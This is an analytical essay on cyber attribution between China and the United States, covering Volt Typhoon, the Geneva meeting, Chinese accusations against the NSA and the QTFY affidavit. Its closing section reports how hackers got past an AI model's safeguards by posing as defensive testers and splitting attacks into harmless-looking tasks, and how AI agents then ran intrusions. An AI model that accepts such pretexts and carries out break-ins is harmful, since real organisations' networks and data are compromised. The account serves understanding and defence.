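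China promoted the reports to foreign readers in an organised way. An earlier SentinelOne study had found that Chinese security companies coordinated their publications on American hacking with government agencies and state media. Global Times mentioned NSA hacking tools or operations 24 times in 2022. In 2021 it had referred to the NSA twice, both times in complaints about global capitalists. In July 2024 it published an article on the same day as CVERC's report, and the foreign ministry promoted the report on social media. Two days later a man at the Chinese embassy in Washington emailed the report to the fact-checking site Check Your Fact, apparently hoping for a favourable verdict. The site rated the claims misleading, and the man had no further comment when it asked him about ThreatMon's reply.

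CVERC's July report misspelled the name of a prominent Chinese university as "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University". Dakota Cary, a consultant at SentinelOne, suggested to The Record that propagandists at Global Times might have helped write the report. The misspelling suggests that the English version was rushed, but it is not evidence about Volt Typhoon.

China's response depends on who accuses it. Weber (2025), in *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, notes that Beijing usually ignores or denies accusations that Taiwan, Japan or Germany makes alone, but launches a campaign against the United States when they join it in making an accusation. He suspects that China sees America's own record of hacking as the easiest way to discredit the whole group. He advises Western governments to correct false technical claims immediately and briefly, to avoid publicizing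 them further.

Chinese diplomats also took the reports to the United Nations. China's representative repeated the ransomware claim at a UN working group on cybersecurity in July 2024, according to Weber. In December, China cited the reports as proof that states should settle how to substantiate attribution before rushing to apply the laws of war, state responsibility and self-defence to cyberspace, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In March 2025, it asked the group to express "severe concerns over disinformation about attribution" in its final report, according to a ministry statement.

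For this purpose, CVERC only needed other governments to conclude that such accusations are unreliable and to stay out of the argument. They did not have to believe that Dark Power had hacked a water utility. China's demand for substantiated facts is close to what the UN experts agreed in 2015, but CVERC's anonymous source and unnamed experts would not meet that standard either.

Much less is known about how people outside China and the West received the reports. Kenya's public broadcaster ran Xinhua's *Report reveals more conspiracies behind U.S. "Volt Typhoon" misinformation campaign*, which described the affair as a farce that the US government had staged. In South Africa, Business Report's *Volt Typhoon III report exposes US cyber forces operations* reproduced an account from the state newspaper China Daily. Both outlets gave African readers the claims in Chinese state media's own words,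 but this doesn't show that those readers believed them, since an editor may print agency copy simply because it is available. Western outlets also spread the claim, though more sceptically, under headlines such as TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon is actually a CIA asset, China claims*.

In April 2025 Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that China had briefed the United States on the investigation reports (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025). He was denying an American newspaper's account of what Chinese officials had said in private about Volt Typhoon.

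## The Geneva meeting: what Chinese officials reportedly said in private

On 10 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility for the Volt Typhoon break-ins at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. China's foreign ministry denied it the next day. If the Journal's sources were right, Beijing privately signalled its responsibility to Washington in the same month that its spokespeople publicly denied it.

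### What the Journal reported

The half-day meeting took place in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to the Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), about a dozen people from the two countries attended. The Americans came from the State Department, the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the meeting. The only Chinese participant the Journal named was Wang Lei, a top cyber official at the foreign ministry.

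The Americans told the Chinese side that it did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, and that Washington would see it as an act of war. Wang then indicated that the break-ins resulted from American military support for Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former US official described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

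The remarks startled the Americans, who had raised Volt Typhoon before and heard only denials. Secretary of State Antony Blinken brought it up with China's foreign minister in Beijing in April 2024, and President Biden discussed it with President Xi Jinping the same month, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*.

The delegations spent little time on Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese operation that had let hackers listen to the calls of senior American officials and politicians. The Journal's sources considered Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation but regarded Salt Typhoon as closer to ordinary spying, which the United States also does to its rivals.

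### An admission at second hand

Some outlets made the story sound more certain than it was. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reported that Chinese officials had "confirmed" the attacks, though it quoted the former official's caveat further down. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave his post a more accurate title, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). Both pieces rely on the Journal and add no new evidence.

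The Journal's evidence is limited because all its sources on the meeting were anonymous and it did not quote a single sentence of Wang's. The former official who described the remarks was "familiar with the meeting" but may not have been in the room. The delegation had also arrived convinced that China was behind Volt Typhoon, so its members were likely to interpret ambiguous remarks as an admission.

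The sources may also have had a motive for talking. The Trump administration had fired the director of the NSA and his deputy a week earlier and was planning to dismiss hundreds of cybersecurity workers. Officials who thought this reckless had a reason to remind readers how serious the Chinese threat was. That could have affected how strongly they worded their account, though it doesn't make the account false.

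Neither government confirmed the account. The State Department did not comment on the meeting but said it had told Beijing it would "take actions in response to Chinese malicious cyber activity". The White House National Security Council declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington did not answer the Journal's specific questions and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China.

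Lin Jian, the spokesman for China's foreign ministry, was more direct. He called the report "complete disinformation" in answer to a question from Global Times, according to the ministry. But he did not deny that the meeting had taken place or give China's version of what Wang had said. The ministry's own transcript has the words "China-US Cybersecurity Dialogue" in its title.

The Biden White House and the Trump transition team both received detailed summaries of the meeting, according to the Journal, and the Chinese delegates presumably wrote their own. If both sides released their notes and the notes agreed, that would settle most of the dispute over what was said. Neither side has much reason to do so, because rivals soon stop sharing useful information with governments that publish what they are told in confidence.

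### The case for a deliberate warning

Most of the delegation thought Wang was trying to scare the United States away from a war over Taiwan. The timing fits that interpretation, since Donald Trump was about to take office and a message to the outgoing administration would reach his advisers, as it evidently did.

Wang's choice of subject also suggests Chinese responsibility. By then CVERC had published three reports blaming either a ransomware gang or American agencies, and he could have repeated their claims. Instead he reportedly talked about what the United States had done to provoke the hacking, which is not how someone falsely accused would usually begin.

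Dakota Cary, the SentinelOne consultant, told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge the break-ins, even privately, only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. He thought Beijing wanted American officials to know it had this capability and was willing to use it. Cary knows how Chinese officials work, but his argument assumes that Wang acknowledged the break-ins. Wang would have needed no special permission just to complain about Taiwan.

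### The case that the Americans over-read a complaint

Chinese officials complain about American support for Taiwan at almost every opportunity. Lin did so in his denial, a short answer about Volt Typhoon, when he objected to Washington using Taiwan to "contain China" and to US-Taiwan military cooperation on cyber operations. He also complained that the US government had authorised the Pentagon to carry out offensive cyber operations, and urged Washington to "avoid miscalculation".

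If Wang said something similar in Geneva, an American could easily have heard it as a confession. Wang may have been complaining that US support for Taiwan causes the two countries' problems in cyberspace, or admitting that it is why China is in American water systems. The former official's description fits either, and without a transcript outsiders cannot tell which is closer to what Wang said.

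The main difficulty with this explanation is that the Americans were surprised. Diplomats who deal with China hear about Taiwan constantly, so the usual complaint would hardly have startled them. The former official did say "most" of the delegation, though, so some who heard Wang may not have shared the majority's view.

Wang's remarks could also have been both a complaint and a warning. He could have used familiar language about Taiwan while expecting his listeners to draw the connection, which he could later deny.

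### How much Wang may have known

Wang works for the foreign ministry. If Volt Typhoon belongs to the Chinese military or an intelligence service, he may know little about it beyond what he has read in American advisories. His remark would then have been an educated guess about his own government, or something he had been told to say.

The Americans wanted to convey that they were also unsure whether political and military leaders far above Wang, including Xi, were fully aware of what the hackers were doing. Xi had at least heard the accusation, since Biden had raised it with him eight months earlier. He could have asked about it after that, so if he still didn't know by December, he probably preferred not to know.

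*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) describes how leaders can claim not to have known about an operation when it is exposed, and blame "rogue elephants" in their own services. The Americans may have been offering Xi this way out by expressing doubt about what he knew, but Wang apparently did not take it. According to the Journal's sources, he gave a reason for the break-ins and did not suggest that anyone had exceeded their orders.

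That makes a deliberate warning the most likely explanation, but only narrowly. A misheard complaint remains possible, and Wang could have delivered a warning without knowing much about the hackers. Even a deliberate hint would not be proof, because governments sometimes hint at more than they are doing. In 1980, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6 was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have removed an incentive for Moscow to seek a settlement. According to Cormac and Aldrich, this meant Britain was hinting at more aggressive covert action than it was taking.

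### Open secrets between rivals

States have long denied things in public that they let their rivals understand in private. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington knew but kept quiet. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that by early 1952 US intelligence agencies had concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. According to Soviet records, the crews shot down 1,097 aircraft.

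Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, argues that governments stay quiet in such cases to keep wars small. If Washington had announced that Russians were killing American airmen, voters and politicians might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union. By staying quiet, each government avoided that pressure and showed the other that it wanted the fighting to remain limited. Carson's explanation accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, according to John Schuessler's review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020).

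Volt Typhoon is different because the Americans had been publicising the break-ins since May 2023, so only the Chinese side was maintaining the secret. Carson's theory covers this too, because a state may keep denying an operation after its exposure to show that it does not want a wider conflict. Dan Reiter, another contributor to the roundtable, compares such denials to a diplomatic wink, since everyone knows what is going on but the culprit will not admit it.

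Cormac and Aldrich call this "implausible deniability". Like Sukin and Hedgecock, they distinguish between others being able to see who is behind an operation and the government admitting it. In 1964, British officials drew a similar line between "untraceable" operations, in which nobody would be able to prove Britain's involvement, and "deniable" ones, in which people might have decent evidence of it but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about one British operation against him in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card.

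China would have had good reasons to keep Volt Typhoon deniable in this sense. Cormac and Aldrich note that open acknowledgement invites condemnation, escalation and retaliation. The Americans had just told Wang that they would see pre-positioning as an act of war. If Xi had claimed responsibility on television, Congress would have asked what the president was going to do about it. A private hint could reach the officials who would advise the president in a Taiwan crisis, without forcing anyone to respond. It also let China keep telling other governments that Volt Typhoon was an American invention.

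The hint still had to be clear enough to work. British special forces raided Indonesia in the 1960s partly to deter its government, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the message did not get through. Volt Typhoon's break-ins would have been an even worse way to send a message, because the hackers were trying not to be noticed. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that states can convey their intentions through covert action itself. Lindsey O'Rourke, reviewing their work in *Article Review 76* (2017), asks how the target is supposed to know that an operation is meant as a signal. Wang's remarks in Geneva could have explained that the break-ins were meant as one.

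O'Rourke's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that covert action usually demands less of a state than open action, so a rival may read it as a sign of weak commitment. The same applies to a remark that Beijing can disown the next day. The remark may show that China wanted Washington to worry about the US power grid, but it is poor evidence for Cary's further claim that China is willing to attack the grid.

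Schuessler also doubts that Carson's theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. He argues that rivals keep their part in a war secret when they can accept losing it, and that neither country could easily accept losing that one. His objection applies less to the Geneva meeting, which took place in peacetime, when both governments still had a strong interest in avoiding a war. Once a war began, China might see little point in denying that it had switched off an American city's water.

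### Public denials and private beliefs

China's public position did not change after Geneva. In August 2026, American prosecutors seized websites that they said Chinese state hackers had used. Lin replied that the accusation "lacks evidence" and accused the NSA of pre-positioning in Chinese infrastructure (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). The break-ins also continued, DiMolfetta reported in October 2026. This is not evidence for or against a warning at Geneva, because China would want to keep its access whether or not it had issued one.

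Lin's denial of the Journal's story doesn't help us choose between the explanations either, because he would have issued it whether Wang was complaining or giving a warning.

The Americans were also blunter in private. In May 2024 Fick told reporters that Volt Typhoon violated the UN framework for how states should behave online, then softened this to "contravenes" and said it certainly violated the framework's spirit. At the Geneva meeting seven months later, his delegation reportedly spoke of an act of war.

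Public denials are therefore a poor guide to what a government believes, and the Chinese foreign ministry's press conferences offer little evidence of whether an accusation has registered with Beijing. But Geneva is a single case with anonymous sources, and it does not show that Russia or China privately accepts every charge it publicly rejects.

If China was responsible, somebody in its government knew that long before Microsoft published anything, so the Western evidence also can't be what persuaded China. But by December 2024 Beijing could have found a reason to let Washington know, and most of the American delegation thought it was making a threat.

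If an AI agent broke into the same utilities without orders, its developer's government would not have that reason to speak up. The government would not have chosen the targets, and it could not offer to leave them alone in return for a change of policy on Taiwan. It might want to tell the victim's government privately that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would have good reason to say the same, so the victim would have more cause to doubt this reassurance than the Americans had to doubt Wang's apparent threat.

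## China's own accusations against the United States

After the United States and its allies formally accused China of irresponsible behaviour online in 2021, Beijing began trying to portray Washington the same way, according to Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking*. CVERC's reports on Volt Typhoon are part of that effort, but they responded to an accusation against China. In several other cases China made the first accusation, and American officials have had to decide whether to respond.

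### A university in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, does research for China's aerospace and defence industries. In June 2022 it announced that hackers abroad had attacked it. In September CVERC and the security company 360 blamed Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, which they said had used 41 tools.

Part of their argument relied on the hackers' working hours, a kind of evidence American prosecutors also use. The hackers worked almost entirely between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Beijing time, which is the working day on the US east coast, and took weekends and American holidays off. Such a schedule is as easy to fake here as in the 2014 case against five Chinese army officers.

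CVERC and 360 also matched many of the tools to NSA software that an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, had leaked in 2016 and 2017. A match is good evidence if the break-in happened before the leak, when few people outside the NSA had the software. Afterwards anyone could download it, so outsiders would need dated copies of the malware to judge how strong the evidence was. The investigators also named two companies that they said the NSA used as fronts to buy internet addresses, but they did not publish the purchase records. The US government gave no detailed reply.

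In February 2024 SentinelOne reviewed China's allegations to date and found that they lacked the technical analysis needed to validate them. Until 2023, the Chinese reports recycled old, leaked American intelligence documents. After mid-2023, China made its allegations in state media without claiming to have technical proof. CVERC's Volt Typhoon reports, published later in 2024, did make technical claims, but weak ones. Two accusations from 2025 are a better test of whether China's practice had changed.

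### Three names in Harbin

Harbin, in north-eastern China, hosted the Asian Winter Games in February 2025. Feng writes that CVERC later reported more than 270,000 cyberattacks from abroad on the Games' information systems. In mid-April the city's police put three people on a wanted list and said they worked for the NSA. The police also said the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved, without explaining how.

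The figure of 270,000 is less alarming than it sounds because automated programs scan the internet constantly, and a defender can count every probe as an attack. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and CNMF, alleges that a single Chinese platform, QScan, processed over two million scanning and break-in tasks on one day in 2024, more than seven times the Harbin total. Neither number shows how many attempts succeeded.

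Naming three people is a much more specific claim, but the police did not publish the evidence tying them to the attacks. The company 360, which helped to trace them, told Global Times that it had found clues pointing to TAO and to "relevant personnel", which is a modest basis for a wanted notice. Outsiders can't easily check whether the three work for the NSA, because the agency does not normally confirm who its staff are. Washington again gave no detailed answer. The Harbin case therefore fits SentinelOne's description fairly well, except that this time China named individuals.

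### Beijing time

On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security (MSS) accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an. The center generates China's standard time, and communications networks depend on its signal. The ministry called its evidence conclusive, according to CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025).

The ministry alleged that the NSA began in 2022 by exploiting flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal information from the phones of the centre's staff. The ministry did not name the brand, according to Fortune (2025). It said the NSA later used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks.

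This time CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, also published a technical report, which Efficient Ops' *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center* reproduces. The report names pieces of malware, including Back_eleven and New_Dsz_Implant, and describes how the hackers used them to keep their access, move between machines and send data out through encrypted tunnels. It dates the installation of an early version of Back_eleven to between 3 August 2023 and 24 March 2024, and lists internet addresses of control servers. Security companies elsewhere could look for those addresses in their own records.

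That is more than China offered over Harbin, and more than six Western governments published when they blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. The evidence does not settle who was using the servers, since hackers rent or hijack them. The "Dsz" in one malware name is shorthand for DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, so at least part of the identification seems to rest again on resemblance to a leaked tool. The time-centre case suggests that SentinelOne's criticism still applies to the claimed link with the NSA, but no longer to the description of the intrusion.

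The alleged purpose is also uncertain. The headline of Cui (2025), *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, refers to a plot, but the power cuts, transport paralysis and failed space launches the article lists are harms that an attack could have caused. Tim Haugh argued that a rival would want access to Littleton's utility only for a conflict, and a Chinese official could argue the same about the centre's clocks. But precise timing also matters for satellite navigation and weapons, so the centre would interest ordinary spies as well.

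### What Western charges usually add

American charges against Chinese hackers also vary in quality, and the criminal cases are more specific than the Volt Typhoon advisories. The indictment of seven members of the group APT31 alleges that between about June and September 2018 they sent more than 10,000 malicious emails to senior US officials and their advisers, among others. The Justice Department lists targets in the White House and four government departments, senators from more than ten states, and officials' spouses. People who received such emails could check the allegation by searching their inboxes. The Treasury sanctioned two of the seven on the day the charges came out, according to the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*.

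In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and employees of i-Soon, a private hacking company. i-Soon's internal files had leaked a year earlier, so outsiders could compare the charges with them.

China's accusers have also benefited from leaks, and leaked documents can be good evidence, depending on what they are supposed to prove. The i-Soon files came from the accused company and concerned its own customers and targets. The NSA documents that Chinese reports cite are a decade or more old, so they cannot show who broke into a particular network in 2023.

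Western governments also tend to make accusations jointly. The Salt Typhoon advisory, which CISA (2025) announced with agencies from several countries, drew on investigations in more than one of them. These partners are allies, and some may simply trust Washington, as New Zealand did over NotPetya. But a country that has examined its own hacked networks contributes evidence. CVERC mentioned help from foreign partners in the university case, but no foreign agency signed the accusation.

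### The QTFY affidavit

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized domains used by the contractor group QTFY. American agencies described the group's botnet and its dealings with freelance hackers the same day. To get a court's permission for the seizure, an FBI agent set out the case in an affidavit, which the court in San Diego then unsealed. The Canadian news site The Bureau describes the affidavit in detail, in an article that also warns against importing Chinese cars.

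The investigation began in August 2019, when hackers twice tried to get into a NASA server through a flaw that NASA had already patched. The FBI traced the IP address they used to a server leased through an account in the name of a man in Changsha, in southern China. That account was linked to two Gmail addresses, and search warrants served on Google led to five connected accounts. Shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that some of them had the same user.

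It contained years of complaints from organisations that had noticed attacks coming from the group's leased servers. An Ohio medical centre wrote in August 2020, "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." A South Korean financial institution complained twice. These messages are unusually good evidence that the attacks happened, because the writers were trying to stop them long before Washington accused anyone, and most of them presumably did not know who was responsible.

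The FBI also traced two small payments by the group. In February 2022 the group used one of its accounts to pay $85.70 through PayPal to register a domain, from an internet address in Jiangsu province and with an Agricultural Bank of China debit card. In November it used another account to pay $43.83 for a second domain. That payment came through an internet address in Taiwan, but records tied it to a Chinese postal address, phone number, name and bank card. Both domains were built into the group's software, QScan and QTRouter, so seizing them and a third domain disabled the two systems. The payments also gave prosecutors a legal basis for the seizure, since American law lets the government seize property bought with money sent from abroad to promote hacking.

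The affidavit cites MSS payments to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, the company that allegedly ran QTFY, as evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. The FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force add that the company did business with two numbered MSS units, and that traces in the traffic show Chinese government personnel in four parts of the country using QTRouter. The MSS payments are the most important evidence for the charge and the hardest for outsiders to check.

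A payment does not show that the ministry ordered every break-in. QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. The American agencies say its members bought and sold access to victims' networks. A victim that found QTFY's tools on its systems could not tell from them alone whether the Chinese state was involved.

Lumen provides a partly independent check, since it is American and had been working with the FBI on the case for about a year. One of its researchers, Damon Rouse, told The Hacker News (2026) that he had followed the activity for more than 18 months and that both the MSS and the Chinese military were customers.

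The American documents also contain careless errors. The joint advisory gives three different organisations the same Chinese name, and says that investigators first saw one internet address in July 2027, almost a year after the advisory's publication. It also apparently describes the South Korean institution as a US entity. These errors are probably as careless as CVERC's reference to "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University", but none of them bears on who was behind QTFY.

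### Beijing's reply and Washington's correction

Lin Jian, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, said on 27 August that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". He cited the time centre as proof that the NSA was pre-positioning itself in Chinese infrastructure, and said the United States had never responded on the issue. China's embassy in Washington complained that the Americans were using national security as a pretext for restricting Chinese companies.

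"Lacks evidence" is a poor description of this accusation, though it would have fit many Western accusations. Lin's government was also better placed than anyone to check this one, since Agricultural Bank of China is state-owned, Nanjing Xinjiuwei is a Chinese company, and the police could visit the address behind the second payment. Lin did not dispute any of these details in his reported answer. Peskov also did not address the specifics when American prosecutors finally supplied some about NotPetya.

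A revision by the Justice Department the next day would have given him a better argument. Its announcement had listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other bodies as QTFY's victims. According to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026), the department changed "victims" to "targets" on 28 August, explaining that the affidavit "made clear that all were targeted but only some were compromised". A footnote in the affidavit records that the attempt on NASA failed.

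The affidavit describes successful intrusions in September 2024 at three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices. The joint advisory adds that in May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere. It describes many other attempts as unsuccessful, including those on the Senate and a hospital system in March 2026.

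The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* reports that the department has not explained how the error got into its announcement, and notes that most people who read the first version will never see the second. The correction concerned how much damage QTFY had done, but did not change the case about who ran it.

Lin had responded similarly to earlier charges. When the United States charged the 12 Chinese nationals in March 2025, he said a Chinese agency had exposed two American attacks on Chinese technology companies the previous December, according to Xinhua's *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). In July 2026, the United States and Paraguay said they had found an intrusion linked to China in the Paraguayan government's systems. Lin urged countries that join such accusations not to act as Washington's "geopolitical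 tools", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). His reported remarks described Paraguay, the alleged victim, only as an American accomplice.

### Why Washington says so little

American silence about the time centre is weak evidence that the accusation is true, though Lin treats it as an admission. Intelligence agencies commonly refuse to confirm or deny anything about their operations. If they respond this way to true and false charges alike, their silence reveals as little as a foreign ministry's denial of every charge. But if the NSA denied hacking Harbin's ticketing system and said nothing about the time centre, observers would conclude that it had hacked the time centre.

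The silence has a drawback, because officials in other countries hear a detailed Chinese accusation and no answer. Weber's advice to correct false Chinese claims at once, which the German think tank DGAP published, works well for CVERC's argument about the five shared addresses. It is much less useful for the accusation about the time centre, which may be true. The NSA can hardly correct only the false details, since that would suggest the rest are accurate.

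American officials are also more willing to talk about other people's hacking than their own. NSA (2026) announced that the agency had joined the warning about QTFY, ten months after the MSS accused the agency of breaking into the time centre. A Chinese reader could reasonably resent this. It does not make the warning wrong, any more than the MSS's use of contractors makes its account of the time centre wrong.

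### Where the comparison breaks down

The Chinese and US governments hack each other, keep most of their evidence secret and dismiss charges they would rather not discuss. They differ in what happens when somebody checks the evidence they do publish.

The Justice Department had to correct its announcement because a sworn affidavit on the public record did not support it. A judge needs little evidence to approve a seizure, but lying in the affidavit is a crime, and reporters can read it. CVERC first blamed a criminal gang and then an American false-flag operation without withdrawing the first account, and there was no comparable document to hold it to either one. China's police and the MSS also announced their findings without presenting them in a court that outsiders could follow.

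The American case also drew on records that private companies and victims had made for their own purposes. China's accusations rest mostly on analysis by state bodies and by 360, a company that the US government has put under sanctions and that has its own reasons to blame the NSA. The Global Times article that carried Lin's reply also quotes an unnamed expert on two more hacking groups, NightEagle and UTG-Q-020, and attributes their attacks to the United States. It reports that one victim lost emails for nearly a year but does not name the victim.

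The comparison favours China in one respect, because the public already knows a great deal about how the NSA hacks foreign networks, thanks to Edward Snowden and other leakers, and a Chinese timing centre is a likely target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing the accusation an observer thought it 80% likely that the NSA had hacked the centre, and considered the Chinese report only one and a half times as likely to appear if the charge was true as if it was false. The observer should then be about 86% sure. Most of that confidence comes from the NSA's reputation and very little from the MSS report, so the accusation may well be true even though China has not proved it.

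One remaining difference between the two countries is that China hires companies such as Nanjing Xinjiuwei, which lets it describe their work as somebody else's crime, while its accusations against the United States have mostly concerned NSA staff. That difference is shrinking, because in August 2026 the Trump administration decided to recruit private American hackers against foreign cybercriminals, according to Risky Business. If one of them breaks into a Chinese server, Beijing will have to work out whether the hacker was acting for the US government.

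AI may make this even harder. The joint advisory reports that QTFY's members had spent two years researching AI and building it into their work.

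## AI-run espionage campaigns linked to China

In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to spy on companies and governments. In August 2026, the Israeli firm Dream described a similar attack on Taiwan's government. AI agents did most of the hacking in both cases, but people had chosen the targets, so investigators were still looking for whoever gave the orders. Anthropic had records of the hackers' instructions on its own servers, while Dream had only files it found online and could not tell which AI model the attackers had used.

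### Claude and about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the operation in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating it and banning the accounts involved. The hackers, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

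The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests and broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

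Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for instance to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Other researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic based its estimate on the timing and number of requests to Claude, which outsiders cannot check. It could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so it may have missed other work, such as building the system that ran the agents. A day after publishing its summary of the report, Anthropic also corrected the peak speed given there from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests at the peak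 of the attack, often several per second.

The exact percentage matters little for attribution. According to Anthropic, somebody picked the targets and approved the break-ins, and the task is to identify that person's employer.

### What Anthropic published about the link to China

Anthropic's summary says with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the full 13-page report states this as fact. Neither explains how the company reached this conclusion. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, pointed this out and added that Anthropic had not named the targets either. Anthropic did not define "high confidence", and the directive that American intelligence agencies follow on such terms does not apply to companies.

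The report contains a few clues. The targets would interest an intelligence service, and the hackers seem to have handed their access to other teams for longer-term use, which suggests a sizeable organisation. But that description fits the services of several countries. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) says that the operation looks in hindsight like an experiment in how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic had not published anything that specific.

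A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC [indicator of compromise] or attribution hint". Indicators of compromise are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that others can look for in their own networks. File fingerprints would have proved little, because the hackers mostly used free tools that anyone can download. Server addresses would have been more useful, since another company might have recognised them from an earlier intrusion. Anthropic said it had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations.

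The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told reporters that he was not familiar with the specifics and called the accusation groundless and without evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Anthropic had indeed published no evidence of a link to China, though it may have had some. Lin made no counter-accusation in that answer. CVERC had disputed the evidence on Volt Typhoon in three reports, but Anthropic had published almost nothing for it to dispute.

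### Eight agents in Taiwan's networks

Dream published its findings on 12 August 2026. It had reconstructed the attack from nearly 1,400 files in an online archive it came across, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Over four days in July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The agents then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

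The attackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs for running AI agents. When a method failed, the agents searched security research for another and tried again. Like GTG-1002, the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test.

Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and stressed how much careful adjustment such a system needs. Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the target and set an objective. "There was a capable operator in charge," he said (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

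Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July. It described a mix of manual hacking and AI agents such as OpenClaw, which suggests a bigger role for people than Dream's account does. The figures for accounts and records come from Dream and warrant some caution. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work, and the agents' notes in Dream's archive could contain similar errors. Dream described the break-ins as confirmed but declined to share its data with Reuters.

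The ministry said it had determined the source of the attacks but did not disclose it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Taiwan often blames China publicly. In January, its National Security Bureau reported an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. The ministry may have traced only the machines, or it may have wanted to protect its methods, so its decision not to name a source is weak evidence of who was responsible.

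Dream did not name a group either. Its researchers noted that internal communications from the operation were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional characters. Experts told CNN that this made a link to China highly probable, "whether public or private".

AI has made language even easier to fake, because a forger no longer needs a fluent writer to fill an archive with convincing Chinese. An AI model will write all of its notes in whatever language the operator requests. The targets are better evidence. A criminal might sell personnel records, but the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies are more obviously of interest to a rival state. Someone framing China would also have had to attack all these organisations and then count on a security firm finding the files. A Chinese operator is therefore the most likely explanation. It is less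 certain that the Chinese government ordered the attack, since contractors such as QTFY work for both state and private customers.

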